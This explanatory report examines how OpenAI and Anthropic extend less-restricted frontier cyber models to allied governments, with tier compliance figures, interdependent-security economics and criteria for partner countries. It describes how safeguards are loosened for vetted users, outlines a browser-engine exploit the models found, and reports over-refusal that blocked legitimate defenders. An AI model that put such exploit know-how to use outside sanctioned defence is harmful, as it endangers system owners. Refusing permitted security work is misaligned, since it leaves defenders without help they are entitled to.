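# Extending Trusted Access to Frontier Cyber AI to Allied Countries

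## What trusted access is and how it reached allied countries

Trusted access means that an AI company gives vetted cyber defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. The models involved are frontier cyber models, the most capable AI models, which can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Two American companies started such programmes in 2026, OpenAI with Trusted Access for Cyber in February and Anthropic with Project Glasswing in April. By November, OpenAI had given access to its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA and several national cyber agencies (the public bodies that lead a country's civilian cyber defence, such as France's ANSSI). Anthropic had by then announced partners in more than 15 countries.

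### One skill, two uses

A frontier cyber model does much of what a human security researcher does. It reads a program's code, guesses where a check is missing and runs tests. If a guess is right, it can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model trained for security work, to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The model also found a second flaw that could let an attacker escape the compartment V8 uses to contain such damage.

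OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use). This process, called coordinated disclosure, gives a product's maker time to fix a flaw before anyone makes it public. A criminal would have done the same work up to the point of reporting the flaw.

A provider therefore cannot tell defenders from attackers by the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer fixing her own product or from a thief who has copied someone else's. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with attacks, block both. Providers train the model to refuse some requests and run separate filters on what users ask. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according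 to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what a vetted user gains through two example requests. The user first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Defenders need such exploits to test whether a fix holds. The public version of GPT‑5.5 refused and offered a version scanner or detection rules instead. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asked for the exploit to run against a live website. This time the trusted-access version also refused, and only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built the attack.

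In that May post, OpenAI said that its safeguards still blocked vetted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or breaking into third parties' systems. That limit has since changed, or at least become less clear. One example that OpenAI published in August shows GPT‑5.6‑Cyber answering a request for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Security testers have legitimate uses for such a tool, but a thief can also use stolen cookies to get into the victim's accounts.

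### Trusted Access for Cyber, later Daybreak

OpenAI began in February with a pilot based on identity checks, alongside the model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added access tiers, with higher tiers permitting more capability under stricter conditions. Users in the top tiers got GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, which could also examine compiled software when the defender didn't have its source code (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

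Trusted Access then became the admission system for a larger programme, Daybreak, which also includes a code-scanning agent and a scheme for security vendors. WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026) dates the programme's start to May, while TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates it to June.

Daybreak has had two tiers since 10 August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that the public can also use, but keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. Daybreak Red provides GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits.

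The gap between the tiers is very wide for the most dangerous work. OpenAI put together a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting round a login, and measured how often each model complied:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

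These are the company's own figures, and TechRadar could not verify them. The requests were also extreme examples of security work, so the 2.0% does not show that Blue is useless for reviewing code or testing a patch. It does mean that two governments with "access to Daybreak" may be able to do quite different things with it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and gave it only to selected organisations, not the public, so they could search their own software for flaws. They included Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI*. Axios reported around 40 participants in April in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, while Anthropic puts the first group at roughly 50.

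On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more partners to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the common criterion for partners, that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Many of the new partners run power, water, healthcare or communications services, and many others maintain software that governments and companies elsewhere depend on.

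Anthropic wants to release models of this class generally, but it has kept the list short because it believes a safe release requires safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It wrote that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had built such safeguards. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps with no protection against misuse, and Glasswing is supposed to use that time to repair the most consequential software first. Anthropic added that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now slower than finding them. If so, giving the model to more people who find flaws will not by itself get more of them fixed.

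BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* mentions critics who see the restriction as a marketing ploy to make the product look indispensable. OpenAI's preference for wide access could equally have a commercial motive, since it brings the company more customers.

### Wide tiers or a short list

OpenAI set out its side of the argument in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published on 30 April. The company described a rival approach, in which a developer judges such models too risky for most defenders and shares them with only a handful of chosen organisations. It did not name Anthropic, but Anthropic had launched Glasswing about three weeks earlier.

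OpenAI objected that criminals already get useful help from weaker models, and that the strongest abilities will not stay for long with a few American laboratories because techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. (A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.) In its view, defenders gain from this temporary lead only if they use it while it lasts. Those defenders include hospitals, school districts and water utilities as well as large technology firms, and a short list of approved users will miss most of them. OpenAI therefore chose to admit many users, with stricter vetting and monitoring as the model becomes more powerful or more permissive.

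Anthropic and OpenAI agree on more than this framing suggests, and both think the head start will be brief. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, and it plans to grant Mythos-class abilities more widely for specific tasks through a Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for a vetted minority, and in August it delayed its next model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests.

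OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether present safeguards are good enough for a public release. OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad deployment of its current models, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for stronger future models. Anthropic said nearly the opposite in June. The companies were judging different models, which explains some of the disagreement, but perhaps not much. Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, a Croatian report from June, described OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 as similar in ability to Mythos, and OpenAI had already released GPT‑5.5 to the public with filters.

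### Two sentences on allies

OpenAI's action plan covers foreign access only briefly. The company wrote that "cyber defense is a transnational challenge, and many critical systems are transnational," and that it intended "to expand Trusted Access over time, working with trusted democratic allies and partners."

A transnational critical system is an essential service that depends on software, a supplier or a physical network shared by several countries. The existence of such systems is hardly disputed, but it does not by itself support OpenAI's conclusion that allied defenders should have access to the model. A shared system might be safe enough if its manufacturer had the model, or if an American agency searched the code and passed on what it found. OpenAI's conclusion also requires that allied defenders do necessary work that nobody else can do for them, or do as quickly, and that this benefit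 outweighs the risk of giving more people access.

OpenAI also did not say what makes an ally "trusted" or "democratic", and Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, noted that the company had not specified which governments would join. The rest of the document has a domestic slant. OpenAI says that it drew on conversations with experts in federal and state government and in major companies, but it mentions no foreign government among them. It introduced its list of expansions as plans for "the coming days", but wrote that the expansion to allies would happen "over time".

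### Who has access

OpenAI was already talking to allies when it published the plan. Axios reported on 22 April that the company was starting briefings that week for the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get its members vetted and signed up for GPT‑5.4‑Cyber. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the briefings alone did not give members access to the model.

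Anthropic had given access to a narrower group at that point. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was the only known group outside the United States with access to Mythos, according to Bug. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere pressed for access, and European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate.

Anthropic did not name the countries that joined in June. Australia's signals intelligence agency confirmed Australia's inclusion to Information Age, and Canada's AI minister confirmed Canada's to BetaKit. The longer list circulating comes from the *Financial Times*, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. Mint's headline presented India's access as settled, but its article took India's name from that list.

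OpenAI has named more of its recipients. It announced the offer to Ukraine jointly with Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, and it disclosed the European users on 17 November in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Dylan Browne, head of NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), endorsed the arrangement in a statement reported in The Straits Times article *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*.

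| Date (2026) | Recipient | Access | Standing of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Reported by Bug, which also cites the institute's assessment of the model |
| Week of 22 April | Five Eyes governments | Briefings on GPT‑5.4‑Cyber | Reported only, by Axios |
| 2 June | About 150 new organisations, making about 200, with the new ones in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview, once each meets security requirements | Confirmed by Anthropic, without names |
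| June | Australian government and companies | Mythos Preview | Confirmed by provider and recipient, in Information Age |
| June | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview | Confirmed by recipient, in BetaKit |
| June | New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan, South Korea; NATO; ENISA | Mythos Preview | Reported only, by the *Financial Times* as relayed by Mint |
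| 23 September | Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Daybreak, offered in September and in use by November | Confirmed by provider and recipient, in OpenAI's joint announcement |
| 17 November | NATO, through the NCIA | Daybreak | Confirmed by provider and recipient, in The Straits Times |
| 17 November | ENISA, ANSSI, national agencies in Germany and Poland | OpenAI's cyber models | Confirmed by provider, OpenAI |

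NATO and ENISA appear twice, once for OpenAI's models and once for Mythos. Their use of OpenAI's models is confirmed, but their access to Mythos rests on the newspaper report. Their use of OpenAI's models began before the November date. OpenAI said that it had "already provided" the European agencies with its models, and NATO's use had by then reached up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a fragment of text, the unit in which providers measure use). That figure shows only that somebody at NATO was using the tools heavily.

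Which tier of access allied countries received is mostly unknown. The Insider's *OpenAI бесплатно передаст Украине ИИ-систему киберзащиты Daybreak*, citing a BBC report, says Ukraine received GPT‑5.6 Sol free of charge and with loosened limits. That description matches Daybreak Blue. For NATO, OpenAI referred to "advanced cybersecurity models" without naming a tier.

The models behind the tiers can also change. In early September, OpenAI assigned GPT‑5.6 Sol to Blue and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to Red in its developer documentation, *Daybreak Blue* and *Daybreak Red*, but under labels that it can switch to a newer model. By mid-November it had released GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, Asianet Newsable reported in *NATO Leverages OpenAI Tools to Strengthen Global Cybersecurity Networks*. Anthropic's access terms have been even less stable. In June the US government ordered the company to suspend all access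 to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Funding may now widen access faster than diplomacy did. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a programme of subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad.

The recipients are using or considering several suppliers. Ukraine already had AI tools from Google, according to Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026), Browne said that experience with OpenAI's models would help the NCIA "evaluate competing solutions". In early December, UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* listed Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak security company ESET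 alongside OpenAI among the firms with which NATO is expanding its work.

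## Deciding which cross-border systems need allied defenders to have the model

Whether an ally needs a frontier cyber model to defend a cross-border system depends on how the system crosses the border and who can examine and fix it. Windows runs in nearly every country, but its foreign users don't need the model because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, a hospital in Lisbon can install the same update as a hospital in Boston. Nobody can repair a power company's control room with a shared update like this.

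### Shared software, shared suppliers and joined networks

Many countries depend on one another simply because they run the same software, so an attacker who learns of one flaw can use it in all of them. In May 2017, criminals used a flaw in Windows to spread WannaCry, a worm (code that copies itself from machine to machine). It hit over 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England before a researcher found a way to stop it, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The hospitals had no dealings with most of the other victims but used the same operating system.

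A shared supplier creates a different danger because its updates and maintenance tools reach into its customers' machines. An attacker who controls the supplier can enter those machines even if the product has no flaw. The NotPetya attack began this way on 27 June 2017. *NotPetya (2017)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, reports that the attackers sent out their malware as an update to MeDoc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. Inside each company, the malware spread partly through the same Windows flaw that WannaCry used and encrypted the hard drives it reached.

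NotPetya interrupted banks, power, airports and metro services in Ukraine. It then spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, FedEx's European subsidiary and a port in Mumbai, according to EuRepoC (2023), a European project that catalogues cyber incidents. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, although the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack, according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* (2018). Russia denied responsibility.

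Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of eight or more. The White House put it above $10 billion. The security company Cybereason added up only the losses that companies had reported and reached $1.2 billion "and climbing", which CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, thought was well below the true cost. The counts of affected machines also conflict. CCDCOE places 80% of the affected systems in Ukraine, and Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* puts the number there at 12,500. Together, those figures would leave about 3,000 machines for the rest of the world, but Maersk alone had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers, according to Fortune (2018). At least one of those counts must be wrong, but nobody disputes that an attack through a Ukrainian tax program cost companies in other countries hundreds of millions of dollars each.

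A supplier can cause this kind of harm by accident. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments.

Countries also share physical networks, such as power grids, undersea cables and satellites. A failure in one of these can cross a border even if the two countries share no software. In January 2021, a fault at a substation in Croatia set off a chain of failures that split continental Europe's grid in two for about an hour. That was an accident too, but an attacker who could cause such a fault could set off the same chain. The European Commission warns in its guidance that cross-border connections can turn one failure into a cascade, according to OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous*.

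In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and disabled customers' modems. Users in Ukraine and several other European countries lost their connections, and a German turbine maker lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines.

Real systems often combine these links. NotPetya, for example, entered through a supplier and spread through shared software. Separating the links is still useful because different parties have to make the repairs. The maker repairs a flaw in shared software. A shared supplier has to secure its own servers and test its own updates. In a joined network, every operator has to keep its own part sound, and no single company can do it for all of them.

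### Why one weak operator matters to the rest

Economists have studied this problem since at least 1983, when Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* compared how separate efforts add up to a shared good. The usual assumption is that the total is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, the total is the smallest contribution, as with a city wall that protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

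Both rules apply to cyber defence. Finding a flaw in widely used software is close to a best-shot task, because a second discovery adds very little once a competent team has reported the flaw. Keeping an interconnected network safe is closer to a weakest-link task.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rules to computer systems, assuming each party weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the reliability of the whole system. If costs differ, a larger group is also less reliable because it is more likely to include a party for whom protection is very expensive. An American operator that is already better protected than its foreign partners may therefore make the shared system safer by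 paying for their protection than by adding to its own. This is a self-interested reason to give allies access.

Hirshleifer showed that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary shared goods, and laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this. One plausible reason is that a party who does nothing can't count on anyone else to make up for it. Best-shot goods suffer most from free riding, because everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work.

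Kunreuther and Heal were less hopeful in *Interdependent Security* (2002) because they considered what happens when others start out unprotected. In one of their examples, two firms each face a 20% chance of a direct hit costing 1,000. An unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of an equally costly hit spreading from that partner. Protection costs 185 and eliminates a firm's risk of a direct hit, but not the risk from its partner.

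Protection saves the firm 200 on average if its partner is also protected, which makes it worth the price. The saving falls to 180 if the partner is unprotected, because the loss would sometimes have reached the firm through the partner anyway, and protection is then no longer worth buying. Both firms buying protection is therefore a stable outcome, but so is neither buying it, even though both would be better off protected.

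The problem gets worse in a large computer network. A bomb in an airline bag explodes only once, but a virus can damage every machine it reaches. Kunreuther and Heal showed that if none of the other *n* − 1 computers has protection, an owner will pay for it only if the cost is below

*pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)

where *p* is the chance of a direct infection, *L* is the loss and *q* is the chance of catching an infection from any one of the others. With the figures above and ten computers, the most an owner would pay falls from 200 to about 77. As the network grows, the amount approaches zero.

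A government or provider can break this deadlock with a subsidy, and free or cheap model access is a kind of subsidy. The subsidy may not have to reach everyone. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) showed in *You Only Die Once* that if the parties differ, there may be one firm or a small group whose investment makes it worthwhile for all the others to invest. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) found that in a milder version of the weakest-link problem, self-enforcing arrangements between countries can leave every member better off.

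These theoretical models assume that protection works perfectly once someone has paid for it. Searching for flaws with an AI model protects a system only partially, because the search misses some flaws and somebody still has to repair the ones it finds. The theory supports helping weak partners, but it can't show whether a frontier model is the help they need.

### Ten operators

In a hypothetical example, ten operators in several countries share a system that fails if an attacker breaches any one of them. Each operator has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year, independent of the others. The chance that none is breached is 0.95 to the power of ten, or 59.9%, so the system has a 40.1% chance of failing that year.

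| Operators whose own risk falls from 5% to 1% | Yearly risk to the system |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.1% |
| Three | 32.2% |
| All ten | 9.6% |

If the model cuts an operator's risk from 5% to 1%, giving it to only the three American operators lowers the shared system's risk by just a fifth. Giving it to all ten operators lowers that risk by about three quarters. The drop from 5% to 1% is an assumption, and it probably overstates how much the model helps.

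Which operators improve also matters. If one of the ten is much weaker than the rest, with a 20% yearly risk, the system's risk is 49.6%. Cutting three of the ordinary operators to 1% lowers it to 42.9%, but cutting the weak one alone lowers it to 37.6%. Attackers add to this effect because they choose their targets. Heal and Kunreuther point out that terrorists try to attack the airlines with the poorest security, so an airline that improves may send them to another one. If hackers behave the same way, protecting three operators would leave the system's risk above 32.2%.

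The system's risk changes if the breaches are not independent. Suppose all ten operators run the same program. Each year there is a 4% chance that attackers find and use a flaw in it, which would expose all ten at once, and each operator has a separate 1% chance of a breach for local reasons. Each operator's own risk is still about 5%, but the system's risk is only 13.2%, because most of the breaches would happen together.

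One fix from the program's maker now removes the 4% for everyone who installs it. If all ten operators install it, the system's risk falls to 9.6%, the same as when all ten were given the model in the first version of the example, but here none of them has had to use the model. If even one operator fails to install the fix, attackers can still use the flaw there to bring down the system, so its risk stays at 13.2%.

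### Would patches be enough?

A serious objection to allied access is that allies need the patches, not the model. American companies make much of the software that allied countries run. These companies have the source code and can change the product, while a foreign agency that finds a flaw must still report it and wait for the fix. Each additional user also creates another way the model could leak. At least one group had already accessed Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

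The incidents of 2017 support the objection. Microsoft had published a fix for the Windows flaw in March, two months before WannaCry and three before NotPetya. Finding the flaw again would not have helped the English hospitals, which needed to install the update or retire the machines that could not run it. According to Just Security, patches had for years been installed weeks to months after their release.

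Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence, but they concede that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions. Even the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The objection therefore largely holds for widely sold software. An ally with a backlog of updates would gain more from people to install them than from a tool that finds more flaws.

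Even here it assumes that someone with the model will examine the software the ally depends on. Because the search is a best-shot task, everyone has a reason to leave it to others, and the companies that do search will start with the software that matters to them. Allied agencies have different priorities. OpenAI reported in its November post that ENISA had used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, found six in RouterOS, the operating system of the Latvian router maker MikroTik. The makers have fixed all ten. OpenAI's account doesn't rule out that an American company could have found the same flaws, but nobody had reported them until the agencies looked.

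Patches alone were not enough to stop NotPetya. The Windows update would have slowed its spread, but the malware arrived as an update to MeDoc, a tax program, so businesses that kept MeDoc current were more exposed than those that didn't. The weakness was in the supplier's systems, which customers could not have patched.

Governments commission their own systems for taxes, benefits, identity and health records. An American software company has no reason to search that code for flaws and often no right to see it, so someone in the country has to search it, and a more capable model could help. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak for this kind of work. OpenAI says the aim is to help Ukrainian teams find flaws in civilian infrastructure, then develop and test the fixes themselves. The ministry could instead send its code to an American agency and ask for a list of flaws. Using a model the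 provider runs also means sending code abroad, but it lets the ministry choose what to send and do the analysis itself.

**Configurations.** Viasat said its attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device. A maker can't patch a customer's setup mistake, so the objection fails here. But defenders don't need a frontier model to find every such mistake. An ordinary scan can find devices exposed to the internet, such as the nearly 35,000 solar power devices that the security company Forescout found, according to OKDIARIO. A frontier model is more useful where the danger comes from a combination of settings that each look harmless.

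**Industrial equipment.** POWER's *Project Glasswing*, an article in an electricity trade magazine, describes grid operators running decades-old control systems and taking days to apply a patch. Just Security notes that some old systems have no patch at all. Their operators need to know which flaws an attacker could reach from outside and which machines to disconnect. A model could help, but operators need a copy of the equipment to test on, because trying out exploits on a running plant could cause the outage they want to prevent. The need is becoming more urgent because AI is getting better at attacking power and water systems, according to research reported in October (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*).

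An outsider can't search a classified network for flaws, and its owner may not be willing to describe it to the company that made the software. This is a reason to give bodies such as NATO's communications agency access to the model, although sending classified code to a model on someone else's servers is a problem. Classified networks are also only part of what NATO needs to protect. At a conference in November, NATO said its ability to communicate and move forces increasingly depends on civilian and commercial infrastructure outside military control (The Brussels Times, 2026). Giving NATO's own staff access to the model does little for a private port or telephone network unless the operator lets them into its systems.

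**Live incidents.** During an attack, the evidence is on the victim's machines and is useful only for a short time. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, has said, according to UNN, that AI could shrink the time between a flaw's discovery and its use by attackers from years to hours or minutes. If he is right, there may be no time to send the evidence to Washington and wait for an answer. The Polish work on MikroTik is a modest example, because CERT Polska had observed attacks on the routers and could check that the fixes stopped them.

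In most of these cases, an ally could also hire a security firm. American firms already investigate break-ins in Europe, and one with trusted access could share the model's findings without giving the ally access to it. OpenAI planned to work through security companies and other intermediaries in a similar way to reach small American hospitals and water utilities, many of which it thought could not run frontier cyber models themselves. The same reasoning applies to a small utility in Portugal or Estonia.

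This solution could make many organisations dependent on the same few suppliers. Just Security predicts that many will move their systems to a few large companies with early access to the best models. Those companies would protect their customers better than most could protect themselves, but each would also become a shared supplier of the kind that failed in July 2024. Giving a national agency its own access is less efficient, but it lets the country check the supplier's work.

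### A test for a given system

Allied defenders need the model for a particular system if the second question below gets a "no" and the other four get a "yes".

1. Would a failure in the ally's part of the system do serious harm in another country?
2. Can someone who already has the model examine the system and get it fixed in time?
3. Does the ally have the code, equipment or evidence that the work requires, along with the right to examine it?
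4. Is a frontier model likely to find something that ordinary tools would miss?
5. Can the ally act on the findings, by repairing the system, isolating it or reporting the flaw to its maker?

The fourth answer will change as models improve, and the value of acting early depends on how soon attackers get similar ones. Applied to some of the systems above, the test gives these results:

| System | What the ally needs |
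| --- | --- |
| Windows in hospitals | Patches, and staff to install them |
| A national tax program like MeDoc | Access for the national cyber agency, if the supplier will cooperate |
| Old control equipment in a joined power grid | Access, if the operator has a copy to test on; otherwise, help with isolating the equipment |
| Solar devices open to the internet | An ordinary scan and better settings |
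| NATO's classified networks | Access, if the model can run where the secrets are allowed to go |

A system's size is a poor substitute for these questions. Glasswing's focus on code where an attack could be catastrophic is a sensible way to pick the first users of a scarce tool. But in the spring of 2017 it would probably have left out M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax program that attackers used that June to launch NotPetya, which spread to companies in other countries.

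## Choosing partner countries and the bodies within them

A provider has to judge both whether a country needs a frontier cyber model and whether it can be trusted with one. Egypt's defenders may well need one, because most of the internet cables between Europe and Asia pass through the country. A failure there would do serious harm in other countries, and an American company can't repair the landing stations from abroad. But Egypt's government is authoritarian, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named the country as a partner.

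### Six tests that pick different countries

A provider could apply at least six tests to a possible partner country.

| Test | Would favour | Would count against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence treaty with the United States | Turkey, Hungary | Ukraine, Switzerland, India |
| Elected government | India, Switzerland | Qatar, the United Arab Emirates |
| Ability to keep secrets | The Five Eyes, which already share intelligence | Friendly countries whose agencies foreign spies have penetrated |
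| Control of a system that others depend on | Egypt, the Netherlands | Countries that mainly use services run elsewhere |
| Exposure to attack | Ukraine, Taiwan | New Zealand |
| Record of lawful hacking | Countries where independent judges or boards approve and review it | Several NATO members |

A treaty is the easiest of these to check, and treaty partners already have rules for exchanging secrets. But governments sign defence treaties to deter armed attack, so a treaty is weak evidence of how they would use a hacking tool at home. The United States also uses the word "ally" for some countries with which it has no mutual defence treaty, such as Qatar, which has had the legal status of "major non-NATO ally" since 2022.

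Taiwan has an elected government, faces constant cyberattacks and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980. It wasn't among the government partners OpenAI named in July or the countries the *Financial Times* listed for Mythos in June, though it may have unannounced access.

Some of the tests conflict. A country under heavy attack, such as Ukraine, has a greater need for the model, but giving it access is also riskier because an enemy will try harder to steal its accounts. A fixed ranking of countries, like the tiers in the American chip export rule of January 2025, would hide such conflicts without resolving them.

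Control can also mean bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an essay from an American think tank, argues for a coalition of partners that together control the essential points of the AI supply chain. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply things that American AI companies need, and export controls on frontier AI would fail without their help. The United States therefore has a reason to keep these countries on its side, but their bargaining power doesn't show that their hospitals need the model more than Portugal's do.

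### Partners and democratic allies

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the text. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a coalition the Trump administration launched in 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI.

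The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration call themselves "aligned partners" and never mention democracy. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies whose citizens can't vote their rulers out. Both still have a fair claim to be partners in protecting infrastructure. The declaration covers ports, energy and communications networks, and the Emirates will host a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

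The declaration doesn't give anyone access to a cyber model, though one of its five proposed working groups would deal with security and resilience. So far, the coalition and the access lists overlap only partly. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, named Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and South Korea as Trusted Access partners, along with EU institutions such as ENISA. It also described a growing partnership with the United Kingdom on cyber and testing. Four of those nine countries signed in November. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates signed but were not on OpenAI's list.

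All nine countries on that list have elected governments and defence treaties with the United States, so in July OpenAI's phrase "trusted democratic allies and partners" still literally described the countries it had named. Membership of Pax Silica would be a much looser standard. By June the coalition included Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the EU, for which the European Commission signed that month (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

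The record of the Emirates, an aligned partner, is a reason to keep the two standards apart. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the Emirates hack the phones of activists and foreign leaders, including the emir of Qatar, which is now a fellow signatory. Three of the Americans agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges in the United States.

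### What the providers have published

OpenAI's published criteria are mostly about users. In its April plan, OpenAI based access to its more permissive models on a user's identity, purpose and security, and on how many other people the user's work could protect. Its only stated criterion for countries was that they be "democratic".

OpenAI had earlier used the word "democratic" mainly for the technology. *OpenAI for Countries*, its 2025 statement on security, described a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" and countries that would prefer it to authoritarian versions. The partner countries would also commit to investing in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. In this sense of the word, even a monarchy such as the United Arab Emirates can buy democratic AI. Chatham House cites nationwide chatbot access there as an example of what partners receive.

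OpenAI's July announcement introduced National Security Principles for its work with governments, including law enforcement. The company says these principles are consistent with three limits in its contract with the US Department of War, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Read literally, a ban on *mass* surveillance wouldn't prohibit an agency from hacking one journalist's phone.

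Anthropic's stated criteria are the potential for catastrophic damage and its security requirements, with no test for country. It plans to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers, in the United States and overseas. But Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying TechCrunch, describes the fourteen countries on the *Financial Times* list as "friendly to the U.S." Chinese companies write software that runs on hundreds of millions of phones, so a test based only on potential damage should have admitted some of them. Anthropic or Washington is probably also applying a country test.

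### How the EU, Japan and Ukraine got access

In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, and The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* described weeks of failed attempts by the Commission to get it. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) said on 11 May only that Anthropic had not yet agreed. Later events fit this account better. By the end of the month, Anthropic had told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

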